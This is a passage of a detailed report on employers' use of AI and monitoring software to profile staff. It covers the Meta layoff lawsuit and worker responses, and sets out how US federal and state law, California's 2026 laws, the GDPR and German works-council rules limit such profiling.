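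### Why the workers could not prove more

Orrick gave the main reason in his July ruling, writing that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened". They could describe the tools they had used and the leave they had taken, but could not see what managers had looked at when drawing up the list. Wiessner (2026) reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is...* that, without evidence to rebut Meta's account, Orrick said he had to take the company at its word. The plaintiffs' lawyers publicly asked current and former Meta employees to come forward with information.

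Most of the missing evidence would be in Meta's own records. An auditor would need the formula behind the performance ratings, the log of who opened each dashboard before the layoffs, and the layoff rates for people with and without leave in similar jobs. This evidence could equally support Meta or the case against it. The claim about AI would have little support if no manager involved in the selection had opened a productivity dashboard and the ratings contained no activity data.

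The public may never learn the outcome, because Meta's employees had to agree to individual arbitration, which is confidential, as a condition of their jobs. Companies say arbitration is faster and cheaper than court. But Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers who is not involved in the case, told Wiessner that someone who proved in arbitration that a system discriminated could not share the evidence with colleagues. Brian Markovitz, another employment lawyer, expects arbitrators to decide the whole dispute in private with little effect on later cases, according to Black (2026), in *Wave of the Future*.

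It is hard to draw conclusions from the small number of court cases about AI and layoffs. Employers may rarely use AI to decide layoffs, or workers may not find out, may be unable to prove it, or may have agreed to bring complaints in private. Job applicants usually have no such agreement with the employer or its software supplier, so they can bring their claims in open court. The best-known American case about AI in employment decisions, against the software company Workday, is about hiring.

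### Microsoft removes the names

A software vendor can sometimes end a practice faster than workers can at one employer. In November 2020, Microsoft made its Productivity Score generally available to organisations using Microsoft 365. It included figures on named individuals, such as the number of days in the past 28 on which they had sent an email or used chat. Christl, who later studied Microsoft's security tools, was among those who publicly criticised the score as workplace surveillance.

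On 1 December, about a week after the criticism began, Microsoft announced that it would remove users' names from the product and report measures of communication, meetings and teamwork only for the organisation as a whole. It also said it would redesign the display to make clear that the score measured how an organisation had adopted its technology, not how individuals behaved.

Microsoft's change applied to every customer, including those whose staff had never heard of the score. But it covered only one product and removed only one convenient way to view individual records. In 2022, Privacy International found that administrators could still see individual figures in Teams.

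### Agreements, complaints and access requests

Workers with a union can negotiate limits before an employer introduces a monitoring system. In 2023, the Teamsters union and the delivery company UPS agreed a contract that prohibits driver-facing cameras. The ban is easy to enforce because drivers can see whether a camera is pointing at them. Office staff can't see whether their employer is building a behavioural profile of them, so a ban on profiling would also need a right to inspect the system or its settings.

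European unions and employers' organisations reached a framework agreement on digitalisation in June 2020. It calls for employers to link data collection to a concrete and transparent purpose, and not to store data merely for an undefined future use. That would rule out collecting a full interaction stream and deciding later how to use it. However, the agreement depends on national organisations and individual workplaces to put it into practice. A works council, the elected body that represents staff in many European companies, can apply this principle by listing the reports permitted for a particular product.

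Unions can also complain to regulators. A worker who complains alone is easier to identify and has less evidence. France's data protection authority fined Amazon €32 million over an "excessively intrusive" monitoring system in its warehouses. RTÉ reports that unions in Ireland, Germany, Austria and Spain had made parallel complaints.

Some workers begin by asking for their own data. RTÉ explains that an employee in Ireland can make a *subject access request*, which obliges the employer to disclose what it collects and on what legal basis. It also advises staff representatives to ask for the monitoring policy and the employer's written assessment of the risks. An employer's refusal can become evidence in a complaint. In March 2022, Amazon warehouse workers in five European countries made subject access requests together, with help from the union federation UNI Global Union and the privacy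 group noyb.

Employees' requests for their data are more useful when made together. One employee learns very little from a productivity score of 62, but ten colleagues who compare scores might notice that the three lowest belong to the three who took leave. That would be too few people to prove discrimination, but it would give a lawyer or regulator a specific question to investigate, which the Meta plaintiffs found hard to provide.

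### Conversations that leave company systems

Other workers avoid monitoring without challenging it. Research on platform workers, such as delivery riders, has found that resistance continues even where companies block unions and formal complaints. According to RTÉ, workers instead use quiet networks to share what they have figured out about the software.

The largest documented case of employees moving office conversations off company systems is in finance. American regulators require banks and brokers to keep business messages, but many employees used WhatsApp or personal texts. In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay $200 million in penalties for failing to preserve such messages. In September 2022, 16 more Wall Street firms agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission over $1.1 billion. Senior staff and supervisors also used private channels.

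These cases show that many people will hold work conversations outside monitored systems even when their employer forbids it, but not that they do so to avoid monitoring. A banker may use WhatsApp because a client prefers it or because it is already open on the phone. To separate convenience from evasion, a researcher would need to compare message traffic before and after an employer announced new monitoring.

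Moving sensitive conversations from the company's chat system to the phone protects their content, but it can also make a worker look more suspicious to profiling software. The worker's metadata will show fewer messages exchanged with fewer colleagues. Forcepoint's software scored a drop in contacts, which employers could read as a sign of risk.

### Dismissals for simulated activity

Some workers respond to activity-tracking software by faking activity. The usual tool is a mouse jiggler, a cheap device or program that keeps the pointer moving so that the computer never appears idle. In May 2024, the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees in its wealth and investment management business after reviewing allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. Bloomberg reported the dismissals the following month, citing disclosures to the financial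 industry's regulator. The bank said that it did not tolerate unethical behaviour.

A bank has good reason to worry about employees who deceive their managers by faking activity. However, the disclosures don't show how much work the employees were doing. One might have been asleep and taking pay for no work. Another might have broken the same rules to stop a timer from recording the morning as idle after finishing a client's report by hand.

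The dismissals also show that movement becomes poor evidence of work once workers know it is being counted. Vendors can argue that this favours profiling, since a jiggler can't write a sensible reply to a customer, but the argument is weaker for an AI agent, which can open documents, draft messages and generate a plausible day's activity. A count of AI tokens, like the one in the Meta complaint, would be even easier to inflate, because an employee only has to give the assistant pointless work.

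### Employers that expanded monitoring

Many employers have responded to the same technology by monitoring more. In September 2024, the accounting firm PwC told its 26,000 British staff that it would start tracking where they worked from January 2025. It wanted to consistently apply a rule that staff spend at least three days a week in the office or with clients, and argued that face-to-face work benefited clients and colleagues. PwC said it would send employees their own location data each month.

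PwC's attendance tracking is conventional monitoring with a fixed rule, and it avoided several of the problems at Meta. Staff knew the rule months in advance, could see their own figures and could dispute errors without revealing anything private. They may still have disliked being tracked. Keeping a record could also make enforcement fairer than relying on a manager's memory.

Banks have a different reason to expand monitoring. After the penalties over private messaging, they risk another large fine if they capture too few messages, but mostly risk irritating their staff if they capture too many. Employees who evade monitoring can therefore lead banks to monitor more widely, including colleagues who never used a private channel for work.

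RTÉ points out that a licence for monitoring software costs a fraction of a middle manager's salary. Demand for AI training data now gives employers a second return on the same records. But someone also has to review what the software flags, which adds to the cost. An employer that doesn't budget for this work will underestimate what the software costs, and its employees will suffer the consequences of flags that nobody checked.

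## Limits in United States law

An American employer can usually build a continually updated profile of an employee from work email and chat without asking permission. Federal law restricts how employers obtain messages, but no federal statute specifically covers what software infers from them. A few states require notice of monitoring. California went further with four laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, but legislators had already removed the provision that would have restricted profiling most.

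### Reading messages under federal law

The main federal statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. One part, usually called the Wiretap Act, prohibits intercepting communications. Another, the Stored Communications Act, prohibits unauthorised access to messages stored by a communications service. Most federal courts count a message as intercepted only if someone acquires it during transmission. Software that analyses an email archive therefore falls under the Stored Communications Act, while software that copies chat messages as staff send them may fall under the Wiretap Act. Courts have disagreed about keystroke loggers, because a keystroke may travel only from the keyboard to the computer.

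Both parts have exceptions that cover most workplace monitoring. Under the Wiretap Act, the consent of one party to a message is normally enough. If a purchasing employee accepts the company's monitoring policy, that consent therefore covers both sides of the employee's correspondence with a supplier, even if the supplier mentions her chemotherapy in an email and never agreed to be monitored.

The other exception covers the provider of the communications system. An employer that runs its own mail server may intercept messages where this is necessary to run the service or protect its rights or property. The Stored Communications Act more broadly exempts any access that the provider authorises. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), a federal appeals court applied this exemption to an insurance company that had searched an agent's email on its own server.

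Consent can be narrower than an employer assumes. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a saleswoman knew that her employer monitored sales calls. A supervisor listened to a personal call in which she told a friend about a job interview with another company. The appeals court held that she had agreed to let the employer monitor sales calls, but to let it monitor personal calls only for as long as it took to recognise them as personal. The employer was interested in whether she might leave, but the court wrote that "ordinary course of business" can't mean "anything that interests a company". An employer can largely avoid this problem with a policy that covers all use of its systems.

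The Wiretap Act also protects only the contents of a communication, so it mostly does not cover profiles built from metadata, such as whom an employee writes to and how quickly they reply. Private accounts have better protection. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a federal court found that an employer had violated the Stored Communications Act by using login details saved on a work computer to open a former employee's personal email.

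### *City of Ontario v. Quon*

The Supreme Court's main ruling on employers and electronic messages concerns a police pager. The police department in Ontario, California, had issued the pager to Sergeant Jeff Quon, who repeatedly exceeded the monthly character limit and paid the extra charges. The chief ordered a review of two months of messages to find out whether the limit was too low for police work. In one of those months, Quon sent or received 456 messages during working hours, and no more than 57 of them concerned work. Some of the others were sexually explicit.

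In 2010 the court ruled unanimously for the city. It assumed, without deciding, that Quon could reasonably expect some privacy, and found the search reasonable because it had a legitimate work purpose and a limited scope. The department had looked at only two months of messages and removed those Quon sent off duty.

A rolling profile is harder to defend on those grounds, since it covers everyone continuously and may not be created to answer any particular question. But *Quon* applied the Fourth Amendment, which restricts only public employers. Employees of private companies can sue under state law for intrusion on their privacy, though a clear monitoring policy usually weakens their case. In California they can also rely on the state constitution's right to privacy, which applies to private companies as well.

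Earlier in the same dispute, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the pager company broke the Stored Communications Act by giving the city transcripts, because the city paid for the service but had not sent or received the messages. The Supreme Court declined to review that holding. An employer whose email sits on an outside company's servers, such as Microsoft's, is therefore safer relying on employees' consent than on the exception for providers.

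### Notice in New York, Connecticut and Delaware

Since May 2022, private employers in New York that monitor phone calls, email or internet use have had to tell new employees in writing, obtain their acknowledgement and post a notice at work. The state attorney general can seek up to $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one.

Connecticut's older law has the same maximum penalties. It requires written notice of the types of monitoring, but allows secret monitoring when an employer reasonably suspects illegal conduct or a hostile workplace and expects to find evidence. It also defines monitoring as collecting information on the employer's premises, so it is unclear whether the law covers people who work from home. Delaware employers can either give notice on each day an employee uses the company's email or internet, or give notice once and have the employee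 acknowledge it. Delaware's penalty is $100 per violation.

None of these laws lets a worker refuse monitoring. A New York employer can comply by warning that it may monitor all electronic communications "at any and all times and by any lawful means". The employer doesn't have to disclose that software compares employees with their own past behavior or predicts who will resign. New York and Delaware also exempt some automated processes that maintain or protect a computer system. The exemption covers managing the volume of email, but it would not cover an insider-risk score for a named person because exempt processes must not target individuals.

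### California bans inferring emotions

California's four new laws take effect at different points in the life of a profile.

| Law | What it covers | Effect on a profile built from messages | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1883 | AI tools that infer emotional state or collect neural data | Bars inferences about emotion | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 947 | Automated systems in discipline and dismissal | Restricts some inferences and how employers act on a score | 1 July 2027 |
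| SB 951 | Notices of mass layoffs that AI causes | None | 1 January 2027 |
| AB 1331 | Surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Almost none | 1 January 2027 |

Only SB 947 sets its own starting date. Most California laws that don't set one start on 1 January of the following year, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026).

AB 1883 prohibits an employer from using a workplace surveillance tool with AI to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state". It also prohibits collecting neural data (measurements of activity in the nervous system). CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) defines a surveillance tool as anything that collects, or helps collect, employees' data, activities, communications or behaviour by means other than a person's direct observation.

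The law covers written messages because its text includes the word "communications". The Associated Press report *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) describes the ban as covering emotions predicted from biometric data, but the statute has no such limit, which makes it wider in this respect than the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work. Software that reads an employee's chat and marks that person as angry should therefore be illegal in California from January, even if it is accurate.

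The harder cases depend on words that the law leaves undefined. "Emotional state" clearly includes anger and probably stress. It is less clear whether it includes burnout, disengagement or an intention to resign, which is a plan that a person may form calmly. It is also unclear whether the law covers reports on the mood of a whole department. A vendor could argue that these reports describe no individual, while a regulator could reply that the software had to score each person's messages to calculate the average. A vendor might also claim that its model isn't a surveillance tool because it only analyses messages that another product collected.

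The safety exemption may cause the most trouble because its final wording is ambiguous. In April the bill allowed tools for safety only if they did not infer emotions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026). The final law permits a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that the law allows any tool that serves safety, including software that scores anger to prevent violence, or that it still excludes tools that infer emotions. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, because the first would let employers avoid the ban by relabelling their software as a safety tool.

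Earlier versions would also have prevented surveillance tools from inferring religion, disability or participation in protected activity, such as organising a union. Legislators removed those provisions. They also removed the employee's right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The state Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. One sentence in the final text still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty, and lawyers will probably test that wording.

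AB 1883 applies to public and private employers. Like SB 947 and AB 1331, it exempts some aircraft, defence, space and national security work. The exemption applies only where the employer reasonably needs the technology to comply with a federal law, regulation or contract.

### SB 947 and the missing ban on prediction

SB 947 deals with how employers use scores. It covers any process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement, and that materially affects people. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) excludes spam filters, firewalls and databases, among other things. The bill would cover a percentage estimate of an employee's chance of resigning if a manager used it to help decide that employee's future.

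An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If the employer relies primarily on the output, a person must corroborate the decision. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision.

This is weaker than it may seem, because the reviewer can use the same data that produced the score. A reviewer who checked only the login records could easily repeat the models' mistake about Chris, the phone-scam victim in the insider-risk test. A June version of the bill had required an independent investigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026).

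An employer that primarily relied on the system must tell the employee in writing when it announces the decision. The notice must state that a person reviewed the decision and provide a contact. The employee can then request a "meaningful, objective description" of their data that the system used. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier draft would have given the employee a copy of the last 12 months of data, which they could check line by line.

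Legislators also dropped the worker's right to sue from this bill, leaving enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a $500 penalty per violation. Courts can also award punitive damages. If it is proven in such a case that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must show that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This would help people like the Meta plaintiffs, who could not see how the company chose them, but someone still has to prove that the system played a part. The bill does not define "primarily", and an employer that decides its reliance was only secondary won't send the notice.

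The greatest change for profiling came before the final vote, when a ban on predicting workers' behaviour was removed from the bill. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings and 90-Day Notice* (2026) describes the ban in the version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February, which covered systems that try to predict employees' future behaviour, including their risk of leaving. By June, the ban covered predictions of a worker's "behavior, beliefs, or intentions" that the employer meant to use in decisions on matters such as pay, promotion, tasks and training.

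Two narrower bans remain. An employer may not use an automated system to infer a protected status, such as religion, disability or sexual orientation, or to "predict and take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights. The June summary had "or" instead of "and". Because of the "and", software that only lists likely union supporters may be lawful under this provision until the employer acts on the list.

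The corroboration rule does not cover promotions, pay or assignments. It also excludes independent contractors, whom the June version covered. A union can agree to waive the law if the contract does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

### Bathrooms and layoff notices

As enacted, AB 1331 covers only workplace bathrooms, much less than some summaries suggest. GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) prints the enacted text but still summarizes an older draft that protected break rooms, locker rooms and off-duty hours. Employees may leave surveillance tools outside the bathroom, with exceptions such as a badge that opens the door, provided the badge has no AI and can't record sound or video. A ban on off-duty monitoring would have mattered more for profiles that count messages sent at midnight.

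SB 951 adds information to the 60 days' notice that California already requires for many mass layoffs. It applies when AI or other automation replaces jobs and is a substantial cause of the layoffs. According to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the employer must list the number and type of jobs, the functions it will automate and the kind of technology. The law would not apply merely because an employer used AI scores to choose whom to lay off, since the AI would not be replacing those jobs.

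### California's privacy rules

The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to larger for-profit businesses and has covered their employees' data since an exemption expired. Employees can ask what their employer has collected about them and request the specific data. In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general concluded that this right includes inferences a business generates internally. An employee of a covered company should therefore be able to request a score predicting whether they will resign, even if no one has used it to discipline them.

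Regulations under the Act add rules on automated decisions. Businesses that already use the technology must comply by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Akin Gump. The rules require businesses to give notice before use, offer a way to opt out in some cases, and explain the system's logic and its result for the person. They cover significant decisions, which include employment opportunities and pay according to Faegre Drinker (2025), so they apply to some decisions that SB 947 does not cover.

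The rules on automated decisions apply only when technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which National Law Review explains as deciding without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who can interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. If an employer has such a reviewer, the rules do not apply.

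The duty to carry out a risk assessment is harder to avoid. It applies when a business uses automated processing to infer traits from the systematic observation of employees, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Fisher Phillips lists intelligence, mental health, reliability and performance as examples. The published examples of systematic observation include Wi-Fi tracking and video recording, but continuous analysis of email seems to fit too.

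An employer would therefore normally need to assess a rolling profile's benefits and privacy risks. Reports to the state privacy agency are due from April 2028, according to Paul Hastings. The rules don't require the employer to show the assessment to staff, so the assessment may improve a system that employees never learn about.

### Discrimination and leave

Workers anywhere in the United States can challenge a profile that leads to discrimination. Federal law prohibits employers from treating people worse because of race, sex, religion, age or disability, among other characteristics. It also prohibits some neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group without a sufficient business reason. If people who use dictation software because of a disability received lower productivity scores as a result, they could have a claim even if nobody meant to harm them.

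The federal disability law also requires that medical questions to employees be related to the job and consistent with business necessity. An employer that used software to infer depression from emails might be making a medical inquiry even without asking a question, though courts have not settled this.

A more direct argument comes from federal leave regulations, which bar employers from treating protected family or medical leave as a negative factor in decisions such as promotion or discipline. An employer violates this rule if a score that counts 12 weeks of protected leave as inactivity affects its decision. It is hard to prove that the score had an effect, as the Meta case showed.

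California's civil rights regulator amended its discrimination rules to cover automated systems, and the changes took effect on 1 October 2025. The rules also require employers to keep related data for four years. These records may help a dismissed employee more than the new definitions, because a continually updated profile would otherwise overwrite the evidence.

Federal agencies have become less active. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI and employment discrimination from its website in January 2025. That April, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral practices that affect groups unequally. Neither step changed the statutes, and workers can still bring such cases themselves.

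### Organising and outside scores

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who organise or discuss their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer may observe open organising, but may not spy on employees' organising or give them the impression that it is spying. A profile that identifies likely union supporters from private chats would be strong grounds for a complaint.

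The company Perceptyx analyses staff surveys and personnel data and already offers a "Union Vulnerability Index" that flags groups or locations, according to research quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Reporting on groups makes it harder for any one employee to show interference, but an employer could still use the index to decide where to send anti-union consultants.

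In October 2022, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board proposed treating monitoring as presumptively unlawful if, taken as a whole, it would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from organising. The employer would then have had to show a business need. The proposal never became binding law, and an acting general counsel withdrew it in February 2025. Workers must still rely on the older rule against spying, which is difficult to apply when software monitors everyone for a stated purpose such as security.

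The Fair Credit Reporting Act may apply when an outside firm supplies the scores. It covers firms that assemble or evaluate information about people for others to use, including in employment decisions. An employer needs the worker's written permission to obtain a report from such a firm and must give the worker a copy before acting on it. The worker can dispute mistakes in the report.

In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that these duties could cover dossiers and algorithmic scores about current employees. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the statutory definition is unchanged. The definition fits a vendor that combines data from several employers to sell a score much better than it fits a vendor whose software an employer runs on its own email. Reports made to investigate suspected misconduct are partly exempt, so much insider-risk work would avoid the strictest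 duties.

### Business objections and unfinished bills

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Its coalition argued that SB 947 would regulate low-risk software, expose small firms to lawsuits and discourage tools that could reduce bias. The concern about bias is reasonable in principle, but SB 947 doesn't ban scores in discipline or dismissal. An employer with a good scoring tool mainly has to check the score and tell the employee about it.

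Other objections applied more to the drafts than to the final laws. Business groups pointed out that a security camera can't turn itself off during a strike, and that a company's servers will store messages about organising whether or not the company wants them. Local governments feared that AB 1883 could affect ordinary use of Teams or Slack. The enacted version avoids most of these problems by restricting emotion inference and neural data instead of data collection in general. It may still affect some tools that businesses defended, such as software that flags how employees behave with customers, if it works by judging their emotions.

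Employers raised similar complaints about the privacy regulations. CalChamber (2025) predicted "significant harm" to the state's economy. Newsom vetoed a broader predecessor of SB 947 in 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" even for harmless tools. That objection helps explain why the 2026 version requires notice after a dismissal but not before employers start using the software.

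Several wider proposals have failed or stalled. California's SB 238, on workplace surveillance tools, was still before an Assembly committee when its author cancelled a hearing in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB238*. It did not pass before the two-year session ended, so its supporters would have to introduce a new bill. Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings* (2026) reports that a bill to make employers disclose their use of AI died in the Assembly's appropriations committee, and that the state's union federation plans to revive it. Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois and Texas have passed narrower laws on AI at work. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as promotion and discharge.

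In Congress, the Stop Spying Bosses Act of 2023 would have required employers to disclose surveillance and would have restricted predictions of behaviour unrelated to the job. The No Robot Bosses Act of the same year would have barred employers from relying exclusively on automated systems for employment decisions. Both bills expired when that Congress ended. Any successors still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will also expire.

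Federal action could also weaken state law. In February 2026, the law firm Fisher Phillips expected that the Justice Department would sue states over their AI laws and that President Trump would keep pressing Congress for a national law to override them.

### One resignation score in two states

Suppose that in August 2027 a company with 5,000 staff profiles two account managers, Elena in California and Mark in Ohio. Ohio has no general law on workplace monitoring. Neither employee has a union contract, and both have accepted a policy that allows the company to monitor its systems. The software analyzes their email and chat, detects slower replies, fewer contacts with colleagues and growing frustration, and estimates that each has an 80% chance of resigning within three months.

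| Step | Elena, California | Mark, Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| The company analyses work messages | Lawful, with notice under the privacy act | Lawful |
| The software infers frustration | Prohibited | Lawful |
| It predicts resignation from reply times and contacts | Lawful, but needs a risk assessment | Lawful |
| The employee asks to see the score | The company should normally disclose it | No general right |
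| A manager gives a training place to someone else | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |
| The company dismisses the employee mainly because of the score | A person must corroborate it, and Elena gets a notice | Usually lawful |

To comply in California, the company could remove frustration from Elena's profile and recalculate the score. If slow replies and fewer contacts still produced 78%, AB 1883 would have changed very little for her. Legislators dropped a ban on predictive analysis from SB 947. That ban would have prevented the company from using either score to decide who gets the training place.

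Elena's legal position differs most from Mark's on dismissal. A reviewer would have to find support for the decision, perhaps in her manager's evaluations. But employment in California, as in Ohio, is normally *at will*, so an employer can end it for almost any reason that isn't illegal. If the manager read the score, gave it little weight and independently decided to replace Elena, SB 947 would require neither corroboration nor a notice.

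Suppose both had replied slowly because they were on protected medical leave for three of the weeks the software measured. Federal law gives them the same claim if that leave contributed to their dismissal. Elena would learn from her notice that an automated system was involved and whom to ask about her data, while Mark might never learn that the score existed.

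## Limits in Europe, the United Kingdom and Australia

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires employers in the European Union to have a legal justification for every use of an employee's personal data, even to compute a score that no manager opens. It covers message content, metadata and inferences. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators have fined several employers for excessive monitoring, but most of these cases involved warehouse scanners, screenshots and managers' notes rather than software that profiles people from their messages.

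### Why consent rarely works under the GDPR

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for using personal data, including consent, the performance of a contract, a legal duty and "legitimate interests". Consent must be freely given, and people can withdraw it at any time. In guidelines from 2020, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, said that employees can rarely refuse an employer without fearing the consequences. In one of its examples, consent can work because a film crew wants to shoot in only part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere. Employees have no similar alternative when software reads the whole company's email.

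The employment contract seldom justifies profiling either, because the employer must need the data to carry out the contract. An employer needs bank details to pay a salary, but not a forecast of when the employee will leave.

Most employers that profile staff would therefore have to rely on legitimate interests. They must identify a legitimate aim, show that they need the data to achieve it, and check that employees' rights don't outweigh it. The second and third steps test *proportionality*, which means that monitoring must be necessary for its aim and no more intrusive than the aim requires.

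Suppose the company that scored Elena and Mark also employs Claire, an account manager in Lyon. Keeping experienced staff is a legitimate aim, but the company could ask Claire about her plans, and she probably wouldn't expect it to treat slow replies as a sign that she is leaving. A log of unusual file transfers would pass the test much more easily.

Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, including health, religion and union membership. In 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that data can be sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. A pregnancy inferred from moved meetings would probably count as health data for the same reason. The GDPR also protects people outside the company, such as the supplier who mentioned her chemotherapy. The buyer's consent can't replace hers,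 although it would usually be enough under the US Wiretap Act.

### New purposes and risk assessments

Article 5 of the GDPR, its main rule against function creep, requires employers to collect data for specified purposes and not to use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, an employer must consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences and any safeguards. A company that analysed Claire's messages to improve an AI assistant would find it hard to justify using them to predict her resignation. It would also have to tell her about the new purpose before using the messages for it.

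Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk. European regulators' guidance gives the example of systematically monitoring employees' workstations and internet activity. The employer must describe the system, justify why it is necessary and set out how it will reduce the risks. If the remaining risk is high, the employer must consult the regulator. The GDPR also requires employers to seek the views of staff or their representatives "where appropriate", but they don't have to publish the assessment, so Claire might never see it.

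### When a score becomes a decision

Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human review and challenge the result.

Having a manager approve every recommendation does not exempt a system from Article 22. According to the regulators' guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on the score. A court might apply this reasoning to a vendor that scores employees for other companies,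 but it is less clear how it would apply to software that an employer runs itself.

The largest penalty under Article 22 involves drivers rather than office staff. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them. Uber's software suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which covered 2018 to 2022. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls the fine the second-largest under European privacy law.

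"These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the Dutch regulator's deputy chair said, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine. The case shows that ignoring Article 22 can be expensive, but an employer whose managers make the final decision could defend itself more easily.

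These rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would make some automated decisions easier to justify and let companies refuse access requests they consider abusive. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the proposal weakens employees' data rights. Workers who want to see their profiles to prepare a legal claim have the most to lose from limits on access requests.

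On 21 October, EU member states announced their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. The Commission's narrower definition might have helped a vendor argue that coded profiles it couldn't link to names fell outside the GDPR. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

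### *Bărbulescu v. Romania*

European human rights law sets a separate limit. In 2007, a Romanian company recorded about a week of messages that Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales, had sent through a Yahoo Messenger account. He had opened it at the company's request to answer customers. When he denied using it for personal messages, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée and brother. It then dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use.

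In 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour by 11 votes to 6. It wrote that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". It also listed six questions for national courts. The right-hand column applies them to a rolling profile that covers every employee's messages.

| The court's question | A rolling profile |
|---|---|
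| Did the employer give clear notice in advance? | A general warning about monitoring would not tell staff what the software infers |
| How extensive and intrusive was the monitoring? | It covers content as well as metadata, for everyone, with no end date |
| Did the employer have legitimate reasons? | Evidence of theft is a stronger reason than curiosity about resignations |
| Could it have used a less intrusive method? | File logs might reveal theft, and a survey might reveal low morale |
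| What were the consequences, and did the employer use the results for its stated aim? | A score may affect pay or promotion long after the employer collected the data for something else |
| Were there adequate safeguards? | Much depends on who can open the profile and whether staff can challenge it |

No case depends on a single answer. A bank that scans traders' messages for market abuse, tells them about it and restricts access to the results could do well on most of the questions. A company that continuously scores all its staff for loyalty would do badly on nearly all, even if it gave clear notice.

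The judgment binds governments and does not directly bind private employers. Romania lost because its courts had failed to protect Bărbulescu, who received his legal costs but no damages. An employee would normally have to sue the employer in the national courts first, and could apply to the Strasbourg court only after losing there. The case involved people reading one man's messages, so the court did not have to decide whether analysis by software is less intrusive because no person reads most of the material.

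### National rules and German works councils

Article 88 of the GDPR lets countries adopt more specific rules for employment, by law or through collective agreements. These rules must protect employees' dignity and fundamental rights, with particular attention to monitoring. They can't authorise what the GDPR forbids. In December 2024 the Court of Justice confirmed this in a case about a German company that had transferred employee data to its US parent to test the personnel software Workday. A works agreement covered some of the data, and the court held that judges can fully review whether such agreements comply with the GDPR. Germany's Federal Labour Court later awarded the employee €200.

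Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The courts interpret this phrase to cover any technology that can monitor staff, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

This power covers ordinary office software. In 2022 the Federal Labour Court treated Microsoft Office 365 as subject to co-decision because of its monitoring capabilities, and held that a company-wide council should negotiate a company-wide introduction. The council could insist that the employer switch off individual reports or ban particular searches. Since 2021 councils have also been able to call in an outside expert more easily when they assess AI, which matters because a vendor's description may leave out what the software infers.

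However, the right exists only where employees have elected a council, and many German workplaces have none. It also applies only if the employer can access the data. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a council's objection to the use of ChatGPT because employees used private accounts that the employer could not access.

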